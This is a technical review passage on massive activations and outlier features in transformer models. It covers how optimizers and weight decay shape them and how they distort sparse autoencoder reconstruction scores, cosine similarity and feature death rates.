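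He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that the optimizer and the architecture both affect extreme values. They used SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated basis learned during training. They calculated kurtosis from each coordinate's typical size across tokens, so their values, which have a minimum of 1, are not comparable with those above. In a pre-norm model with 125 million parameters, switching from AdamW to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Keeping AdamW but redesigning the blocks to work without the usual normalisation cut kurtosis to 12.0, and making both changes cut it to 1.2.

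At 7 billion parameters, AdamW produced a kurtosis above 600 in the pre-norm model and below 10 in the redesigned one, though both reached about the same loss. Adam's scaling alone therefore does not produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He and colleagues attribute the outliers in large models to the combination of pre-norm and optimizers like Adam.

Results with Muon, an optimizer whose steps don't depend on the axes in this way, fit that view. Su and colleagues report that Muon alone did not remove the outliers from models with 1.4 billion parameters. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that combines Muon with other changes. The full recipe did remove the outliers from a model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

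Elhage and colleagues describe the alignment as a side effect that training does not need, because their rotated models performed as well as the original. But Adam still worked in the ordinary axes of each weight matrix in those models. When *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the parameter space, Adam trained worse, especially when the rotation mixed parameters from the whole model. Adam evidently trains better in the standard axes, but OrthoAdam's nearly unchanged perplexity suggests that Adam doesn't need outliers on them.

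### Large and axis-aligned are different properties

An identity that He and colleagues derive separates the two. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^\top\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side depends only on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and how similar the vectors are to each other, and rotation changes neither. The left side is the same total, written as the sum of a term for concentration on single coordinates and a term for correlation between coordinates. For example, if every token has the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), the kurtosis is 4 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. If every token has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), the kurtosis is 1 and the correlations make up the rest. In both cases one direction dominates, and it would also dominate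 an SAE's squared error.

Fewer outliers on individual coordinates can mean that the large vector has become shorter, or only that it is spread over more coordinates. In Kaul and colleagues' first table, OrthoAdam lowered the largest activation from 432 to 43.5, a factor of about 10. Spreading alone could explain this drop, because a GPT-2 model of this size normally has 768 coordinates, and spreading one large value evenly over them without changing the vector's length would divide it by about 28. But in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the first token's average peak fell from 56,798 to 182, a factor of 312. Spreading alone would require more than 97,000 coordinates, far more than the model has, so the vector must have become shorter. That comparison changed both the optimizer and the softmax, so we can't credit OrthoAdam alone.

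### Chance selects the coordinate

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed individual coordinates through training. They trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters and analysed saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Small models often fall short of the usual threshold of 100, so they tracked the largest coordinate at the sink token instead. In two models, they compared runs that differed only in the random seed:

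| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The Pythia runs have no coordinate in common. The two 51M runs share coordinate 399, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but this is a single pair of runs. Overall, these results are what we would expect if Adam favours axes in general and the specific axis is random. They also support the inference that Mixtral was built from Mistral-7B, since two independently trained models would rarely both have massive activations at coordinate 2070.

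The coordinates that carry the extreme values are settled early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that end up with the largest values are already the top three at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51M model, the top coordinate changes from 221 to 308 and then to 207, and it stays 207 from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

### Weight decay limits the growth

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* shows experimentally that weight decay holds back activation growth, although its subtitle includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". McClendon and colleagues continued training the 51M model for 8,000 steps from a checkpoint near its peak. The median magnitude at the sink token kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on the normal schedule. The largest coordinate was noisier and only levelled off at the constant rate,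 so the clearest causal evidence is about the overall scale of activations.

They also trained with four strengths of weight decay, from 0.05 to 0.4. Stronger decay made the largest coordinate peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of decay. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore lowers the peak by about 30%. A simple balance gives this result. If the optimizer's push on a coordinate of size $m$ weakens as $c/m$ while decay pulls back with $\lambda m$, growth stops when

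$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ to fit the measured peaks, so the peaks don't confirm it. Better evidence is that, before the peak, the weights writing to the coordinate grew in proportion to the square root of training time, as they would under a push of $c/m$.

The balance does not explain the later decline. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the norm of those weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. These figures imply that the activation fell from about 45 to 37, well below the usual threshold for a massive activation. The results may not carry over exactly to values in the thousands, but they agree with the 7-billion-parameter models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where the largest activation tripled without weight decay. Sun and colleagues also found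 there that the learning rate affects size. The largest activation was 1,447 at a rate of 0.000075, 3,818 at 0.0003 and 2,723 at 0.0012.

Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, so it can limit a value's size but cannot move it onto an axis. Adam may affect both the size of values and their alignment with axes. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient supported growth of the large coordinates at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01. When McClendon and colleagues applied an approximation of Adam's scaling, the rate rose above 0.01 for large coordinates but stayed near zero for random ones. Under Adam, a constant gradient of 0.001 produces the same update as a constant gradient of 1, so a small but steady gradient on one coordinate's weights can overcome decay. This might be part of how Adam concentrates large values on axes.

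### A few coordinates outlast the rest

Many coordinates grow large before a few dominate. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. The ratio of the largest coordinate to the median had mostly settled by about step 10,000, but the gap between the leading group and the other coordinates kept widening until the end of training. The 51M model never reached the stage where a few coordinates dominate, and its largest coordinate stayed close in size to the next largest.

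The three surviving coordinates partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing one lowered the average share of attention going to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why these three survived. Adam's scaled updates had supported the coordinates that later collapsed about as much as the ones that lasted.

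McClendon and colleagues suggest that a sink will re-form on other coordinates if someone suppresses the current ones. The comparison of seeds does not show this, because each seed is a separate training run. When the researchers zeroed the weights that write to the largest coordinate in the 51M model and resumed training, the same coordinate began to grow back.

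## How extreme values distort means, variances and reconstruction scores

The effect of extreme coordinates on an SAE depends mainly on how far they shift the mean of the activation vectors and how much they inflate the variance. Which coordinates of a model become extreme is partly due to chance and makes little difference to the SAE.

Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. Outlier severity is

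$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced $\gamma$ to predict how many features of an SAE are dead before training begins. Delisle and Tan work with PC1's share of the variance,

$$w_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lVert\sigma\rVert^2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the variance along PC1. The squared length of $\sigma$ is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which is the total variance.

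### A spike and an offset

Two invented data sets show how far apart $\gamma$ and $w_1$ can be. In both, every token has an ordinary part with a mean of zero and a total variance of 3,600, spread evenly over 100 directions, so its length is typically about 60. Each data set also has one direction with extreme values. In the spike data, one token in 128 has a value of 3,000 in that direction and the rest have 0. In the offset data, every token has a value of 3,000.

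If a share $p$ of tokens has the value $a$ and the rest have 0, the mean is $pa$ and the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. This gives:

| | Spike data | Offset data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean along the extreme direction | 23.4 | 3,000 |
| Variance along the extreme direction | 69,763 | 0 |
| Total variance | 73,363 | 3,600 |
| $w_1$ | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.09 | 50 |

Larger spikes would not raise $\gamma$ much. Even with no other variance, a spike at a share $p$ of tokens gives

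$$\gamma = \frac{pa}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,a} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

which is 0.089 for one token in 128, whatever the size of $a$. A value has to be present at more than half of all tokens before it can bring $\gamma$ above 1 by itself.

Mean-centring, which subtracts $\mu$ from every vector, completely solves the problem in the offset data because only the ordinary part remains. In the spike data, it subtracts 23.4 from every token, which leaves the extreme token at 2,976.6 and the variance unchanged. Variance is measured from the mean, so centring can never change $w_1$. It cannot change an SAE's FVU either, as long as the reconstruction shifts along with the data. Simon and colleagues report that in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Centring does not change that concentration.

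In the spike data, $w_1$ also depends on sequence length, so a value of $w_1$ means little unless the length is given too. If the spike occurs once per sequence, lengthening sequences from 128 to 4,096 tokens lowers $w_1$ from 0.95 to 0.38. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, where $w_1$ was 0.88 with contexts of 128 tokens, 0.67 with 512 and 0.33 with 2,049.

### Measuring from zero instead of the mean

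Some studies skip the centring and measure squared magnitude from zero. According to Delisle and Tan, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, and showed that large token norms can make one direction account for most of the total. A simple bound explains why. Take the direction of the longest vector, $x_0$. That vector alone contributes $\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ along it, so the leading direction's share of the total is at least

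$$\frac{\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}.$$

The uncentred share is 0.95 for one vector of length 3,000 among 127 of length 60. It is even higher, at 0.9996, for the offset data, although the direction in question has no variance. We therefore can't tell from a high uncentred share whether centring would help.

Comparing the direction of the mean with PC1 doesn't settle whether PC1 reflects an offset that centring would remove either, because a rare spike also pulls the mean in its own direction. Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between the two in Pythia-1.4B, ignoring sign, but in the spike data the cosine would be 1. The relevant quantity is the length of the mean relative to the spread, which $\gamma$ measures.

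### Why the axes do not matter

Rotating every vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$ leaves $\gamma$ and $w_1$ unchanged, even though the definition of $\gamma$ uses per-coordinate standard deviations. The mean becomes $R\mu$, which has the same length as $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $R\Sigma R^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma$. The sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total variance $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, and the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, therefore also stay the same.

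After a Hadamard rotation, no coordinate of the invented data would stand out, but the spike data would still have a $w_1$ of 0.95 and the offset data would still have a $\gamma$ of 50.

Rotation doesn't change the SAE's task either. If we replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $RW_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ with $Rb_{\text{dec}}$, every feature has the same activation on the rotated vector as on the original, and the reconstruction error has the same length. Adam's updates depend on the axes, so an SAE trained with it could still differ somewhat after a rotation. But the best achievable loss would be the same, and so would the distribution of the initial weights if it favours no axis.

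Simon and colleagues attribute dead features to "dimension-level activation outliers", meaning coordinates with a large mean and little variation. But their argument depends only on the mean vector being long, so it would work just as well if that length were spread over every coordinate.

### How GPT-2 can have a high $w_1$ and a low $\gamma$

The published figures for GPT-2 seem to conflict. Delisle and Tan find a $w_1$ of 0.97 in a middle layer, one of the highest values among their models. Simon and colleagues, however, give GPT-2 as their example of a model with $\gamma$ below 1, where centring makes little difference.

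The spike data have both properties, and GPT-2's activations resemble them. Only 1.4% of the tokens in Delisle and Tan's sample have very long vectors. Leaving out the first position of each text lowered $w_1$ from 97% to 4%.

Delisle and Tan measure raw activations, while Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token's vector before computing $\gamma$, which makes all vectors about equally long. After LayerNorm, the extreme direction in the spike data would hold less than 1% of the variance. In the offset data, $\gamma$ would remain at about 50 because the vectors are already nearly equal in length.

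Simon and colleagues normalise because differences in length between token vectors can hide an offset. Suppose every token has an offset of 300 and an ordinary part with variance 3,600, so $\gamma$ is 300/60 = 5. Now let one token in 128 also have a value of 3,000 in another direction. The total variance rises to 73,363 and $\gamma$ falls to 1.1, although 127 of every 128 tokens are unchanged. Scaling all vectors to the same length brings $\gamma$ back up to about 4.3.

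Normalised vectors are also better for predicting which features start out dead. An SAE's biases are usually zero at the start of training, so a token vector that is ten times as long makes every feature's input ten times as large. The signs and order of those inputs stay the same, so the same features fire. But squared error grows with the square of the length, so the raw activations and their $w_1$ are the right basis for reconstruction scores, unless the SAE itself works on normalised vectors.

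### Cosine similarity

Researchers had run into the same problem when they compared embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences. The usual measure is cosine similarity, $x\cdot y/(\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$. For two tokens from the offset data whose ordinary parts are 60 long and unrelated, it is

$$\frac{3{,}000^2}{3{,}000^2 + 60^2} = 0.9996.$$

The cosine similarity between two tokens' activations is 1 if their ordinary parts are identical and 0.9992 if those parts are exact opposites, so any two tokens look almost the same.

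There is an exact link to $\gamma$. For vectors of length one, the average cosine between random pairs is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2 = 1$. The average cosine is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5. In a middle layer of ESM3, a protein language model, Simon and colleagues report a $\gamma$ of about 8, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.985.

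*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed this problem in language model embeddings, where a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity and hide how good the embeddings are. The paper's remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This corrects both offsets and inflated variances, but it corrects the variances only when they are concentrated on a few coordinates. After a Hadamard rotation, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would achieve little.

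*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when the problem matters in practice by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven data sets, in which people had judged whether pairs of sentences mean the same or how similar they are. The main predictor of how much another measure improved on cosine was the share of variance held by the single most variable coordinate. In the nine encoders where this share was above 1%, the best alternative's rank correlation with the human labels was on average 0.055 higher than cosine's. In the other ten, the gain was 0.001.

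GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with one coordinate holding 41% of its variance and an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences. The formula above then gives a $\gamma$ of about 16 for sentence vectors scaled to length one, whereas Simon and colleagues give a value below 1 for single tokens. Averaging could explain part of this difference, because Parupudi represents a sentence in GPT-2 by the average of its token vectors. For example, a spike of 3,000 on the first token would add 250 in that direction to the average for every 12-token sentence. Averaging thus turns the spike into an offset that varies with sentence length. How much this contributes depends on the layer, since GPT-2 cancels most of its massive activations near the end of the network.

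A high average cosine is not harmful in itself. The encoder multilingual-E5-large has an average of 0.707, but its variance is well spread and no alternative measure improves on cosine. The offset data suggest a reason, since their cosines all lie between 0.9992 and 1 but still rank the pairs correctly if the ordinary parts are equally long. A large component that varies from sentence to sentence can change that ranking. This fits Parupudi's finding that the gain over cosine correlated at 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of the variance, but at only 0.69 with the average cosine.

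To check the cause, Parupudi removed the ten leading principal components from each encoder. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's average rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components carried some useful information.

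The measures that outperform cosine similarity compare the order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so they depend on the choice of axes. A rotation would spread the dominant value over all coordinates and probably remove most of these measures' advantage. Unlike an SAE's squared error, they benefit from the way Adam aligns extreme values with individual coordinates.

### Splitting the reconstruction score

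An SAE's reconstruction score can hide errors for the same reason that cosine hides differences. To see how much it hides, let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1, and split the error $e = x - \hat x$ into a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up:

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert e_{1}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2.$$

The total variance $V$ splits in the same way, into $w_1V$ along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ outside it. We can now define an FVU for each part by dividing its average squared error by its own variance. The average squared error along PC1 is then $w_1V\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ and the rest is $(1-w_1)V\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$. Adding them and dividing by $V$ gives Delisle and Tan's formula:

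$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The total is a weighted average, and when $w_1$ is close to 1, the content part has almost no weight. If the SAE rebuilds PC1 nearly perfectly, the first term disappears and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

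In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1. An SAE that rebuilt PC1 perfectly and ignored everything else would explain 99.888% of the variance. The trained SAEs explain 99.963%, so they recover 0.075 of the remaining 0.112 percentage points, or 67%, and miss 33%. The total FVU of 0.00037 is therefore about 890 times smaller than the content FVU of 0.33.

The correction changes how the models compare:

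| Model | $w_1$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

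The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest total FVU, 180 times that of the Qwen SAEs. In this case, the content scores agree better with the effect on the models' predictions. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.115 for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen SAE makes hardly any error along PC1, so most of the increase in loss probably comes from its errors in other directions.

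The Qwen SAEs miss a third of the content variance using 64 features per token, which is less than principal components miss with the same number per token. Using the 64 components that follow PC1 misses 59% of the content variance, and choosing the best 64 separately for each token misses 47%.

The same arithmetic applies to image models. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs for DINOv2-base had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. For the version with registers, which has no dominant PC1, the values were 0.428 and 0.441. The SAEs for the version with registers are 33 times worse by total FVU but only 1.3 times worse by content FVU.

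### Ratios for released SAEs

Many researchers download SAEs instead of training them. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public collections. Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, while Llama Scope and Qwen Scope cover models from Meta and Alibaba. The table gives the median ratio for each collection:

| Collection | Model | Median ratio | Basis of the score |
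|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | All tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | Without start and end tokens |
| Pythia SAE | Pythia-160M | 1.49 | Contexts of 2,049 tokens |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | Without start and end tokens |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.03 | Normalised vectors |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | Without start and end tokens |

The last column explains much of the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position lowers $w_1$ from 97% to 3%, and a $w_1$ of 3% implies a ratio of 1.03. The same OpenAI SAE has a ratio of 1.03 on the normalised vectors it encodes and 10.9 on the original vectors. The Pythia ratio of 1.49 comes from long contexts, where extreme tokens are rare. The same SAE has a ratio of 8.1 with contexts of 128 tokens.

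A median can also hide differences between layers. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all four Gemma Scope SAEs have a ratio of 1.555, far above the collection's median, even though their content FVU ranges from 0.23 to 0.39. The formula predicts this agreement because $1/(1-w_1)$ depends only on the activations. The ratio measures how misleading the score is at that layer, not the quality of the SAE.

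Total FVU usually ranks SAEs correctly if they come from the same layer and are scored on the same tokens, because each score is off by the same factor. The ranking becomes unreliable when the SAEs differ in how well they reconstruct PC1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening the activations before training (evening out their variance across directions) cut content FVU by 39% but made total FVU 2.4 times as large.

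Qwen Scope's ratio of 98.8 is harder to interpret because its developers removed vectors of extreme length from the training data. Scoring these SAEs on all tokens therefore includes vectors unlike any they were trained on. In layer 7, one SAE has a total FVU of 1.02 and a content FVU of 178. It does worse than always predicting the mean, and about half of its total error lies along PC1, so the approximation fails here. When Delisle and Tan excluded the longest vectors, about 0.8% of tokens, the ratio in the early and middle layers fell to about 1.03.

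A few tokens can greatly affect an SAE's reconstruction score. A Qwen Scope SAE for layer 30 explains 92.6% of the variance on all tokens, but only 71.6% without the longest 0.8% of vectors. Removing those vectors hardly changes its content FVU, which rises from 0.295 to 0.308.

### Whether the remaining variance is "content"

Delisle and Tan use the word "content" for everything outside PC1, which suggests that PC1 carries none. Much of their evidence supports this. They trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions in text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average accuracy was 86.2% with the full vectors, 86.3% without PC1 and 38.7% with PC1 alone. Random guessing would give about 35%. The other seven models showed nearly the same pattern.

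But the model does need PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with a constant, either the average over all tokens or the average for that position in the text, and measured the model's loss:

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
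| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, the average for the position works as well as the real value, or nearly as well. The part of PC1 that these models use is therefore almost the same in every text, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations act as biases. In Qwen, the average for the position isn't enough. PC1 holds 99.7% of Qwen's variance even without the first position, so it probably also marks later tokens that have massive activations. Which tokens those are depends on the text, so PC1 would carry a narrow kind of information about the text.

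PC1 also varies a little among ordinary tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's value along PC1 has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with how common the token is, even among tokens after the first position. Removing PC1 doesn't lose this information, because a linear regression on the rest of the vector predicts token frequency equally well. Removing it does lose information in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 alone explains 32% of the variation in how surprising the next token is, the rest of the vector explains 19%, and the full vector explains 55%. This is probably because PC1 singles out the start token, and the first word after it is hard to guess.

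The name is accurate only when massive activations produce PC1. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance and may well carry ordinary information, as the leading components did in Parupudi's well-spread encoders.

The part of the activations outside PC1 also includes information that isn't content in the everyday sense, such as a token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a linear regression can predict position almost perfectly from that part. Tokens with very long vectors make up 1.9% of the Qwen sample but account for about a quarter of the SAE's error outside PC1. In a smaller sample, leaving out such tokens lowered the content FVU from 0.32 to 0.28. PC1 still held at least 95% of the variance among the remaining tokens, so in this model the distortion doesn't come only from the most extreme vectors.

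## Why a constant offset leaves autoencoder features dead

With the same SAE settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Even within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Dead features waste capacity. If 70% of an SAE's 32,000 features are dead, at most 9,600 can represent anything.

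Most of the features were already dead before the first training step. An SAE starts with random encoder weights, and if the activations have a large constant offset, most of these random features cannot fire on any input. The researchers first suspected that extreme values disrupt training by distorting the gradients, but that would not explain features that were dead before training began.

### A fixed shift and a varying signal

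Before ReLU, feature $i$ has the value $z_i = w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder. This is its pre-activation. The biases start at zero, so they play no part yet. Splitting the activation vector into its mean and the rest gives

$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. The second, the signal, varies from token to token and averages zero.

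In the offset data from the previous section, every token has a value of 3,000 in one direction and an ordinary part about 60 long. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Each encoder row starts as a random vector of length one, so its weight in any given direction is typically about 1/64. The offset therefore typically shifts a feature's value by around +47 or −47, while the signal from the ordinary part has a standard deviation of only 0.94 and rarely exceeds 4 in 100,000 tokens. A feature with a shift of −47 never fires, and one with a shift of +47 has a positive value at every token. Only about 7% of features have a shift between −4 and 4, which lets them be on for some tokens and off for others.

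A TopK encoder has a stricter condition for a feature to stay alive, because the feature must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one token. With 8,192 features and $k = 64$, the 64 largest shifts in the example are above about 113. The signal can add only about 4, so nearly the same features are selected at every token and about 99% never fire.

Simon and colleagues call the two cases dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. In both, the feature's output is zero for every token, so a small change to its encoder weights has no effect on the loss. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and gradient descent can't revive the feature.

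### Deriving the death rates

The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt d$. The shifts caused by $\mu$ therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across features. The typical length of $x-\mu$ is $\lVert\sigma\rVert$, so the signal's standard deviation is about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Dividing the first standard deviation by the second gives the outlier severity, $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$. Since $d$ cancels, the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, with 384 coordinates, and to models with 4,096.

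A feature with a shift of $-t$ gets above zero only if its signal exceeds $t$ at some token. If the signal is normal, the expected number of such tokens among $N$ is

$$N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt d}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Simon and colleagues treat the feature as dead when this number is below one. The limit is then $C$ standard deviations of the signal, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, which is 4.26 for $N = 100{,}000$. The share of features with a shift below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ is

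$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For TopK, the bar is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, as long as $\gamma$ is large enough for the signal to hardly affect the ranking. This shift is $t_k\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. A feature dies if its own shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below the bar:

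$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) = \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This rate includes the features that are dead-by-ReLU, since a feature that never gets above zero never clears the higher bar either. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42 and the formulas give:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
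| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Towards infinity | 50% | 99.2% |

At very high $\gamma$, the sign of the shift alone determines whether a feature gets above zero, and half the shifts are negative. The number of tokens matters little. With a million tokens, $C$ is 4.75 and the ReLU rate at $\gamma = 5$ falls from 20% to 17%.

The TopK value for $\gamma = 1$ is probably too low, because the signal then affects the ranking as much as the shift does. At each token, the pre-activations have a standard deviation across features of about $\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}/\sqrt d$. Using this to set the threshold replaces $t_k$ with $t_k\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^2}$, which raises the value at $\gamma = 1$ to about 20% but hardly changes the value at $\gamma = 5$.

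### Comparing the formulas with real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic vectors, each the sum of five out of 100 known directions plus an offset on one coordinate. Death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$. The ReLU formula matched them closely, as did the TopK formula when $\gamma$ was above about 3. Varying the spread while keeping the mean fixed gave the same curves, so death rates depend on the ratio of the mean to the spread.

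They then measured $\gamma$ and the death rates of untrained SAEs in 454 layers of 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The Spearman correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate, which would be 1 if both ranked the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. These correlations are strong for formulas with no parameters fitted to the data, although layers of the same model are not independent tests. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of features are dead, and they measured 98%.

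If the token vectors are not first scaled to the same length, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B is −0.61, because the layers with the largest offsets also have the most uneven vector lengths.

The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features in some layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, a related protein model, because the signals in those layers have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal a feature received was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. That is enough to keep some features with very negative shifts alive. At $\gamma = 10$, raising $C$ from 4.26 to 8 lowers the predicted death rate from about a third to about a fifth. That drop is similar in size to the errors of 5 to 15% that Simon and colleagues report.

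### Recovery during training

The SAE subtracts the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from every input, so training could in principle remove the shift by moving the bias to the mean. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations for up to 2 million steps to see how long this takes, and held the bias fixed in some runs.

At $\gamma = 20$, the features that were dead because their activations were too small to make the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, whether or not the bias was trainable. The features that fire from the start soon learn to reconstruct the mean, which takes very large activations because their decoder columns have length one. Once they have captured the mean, their activations shrink, so the threshold for the top $k$ falls and other features can fire.

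Dead-by-ReLU features recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. With a fixed bias, they stayed dead permanently, because only the bias can bring their pre-activations above zero.

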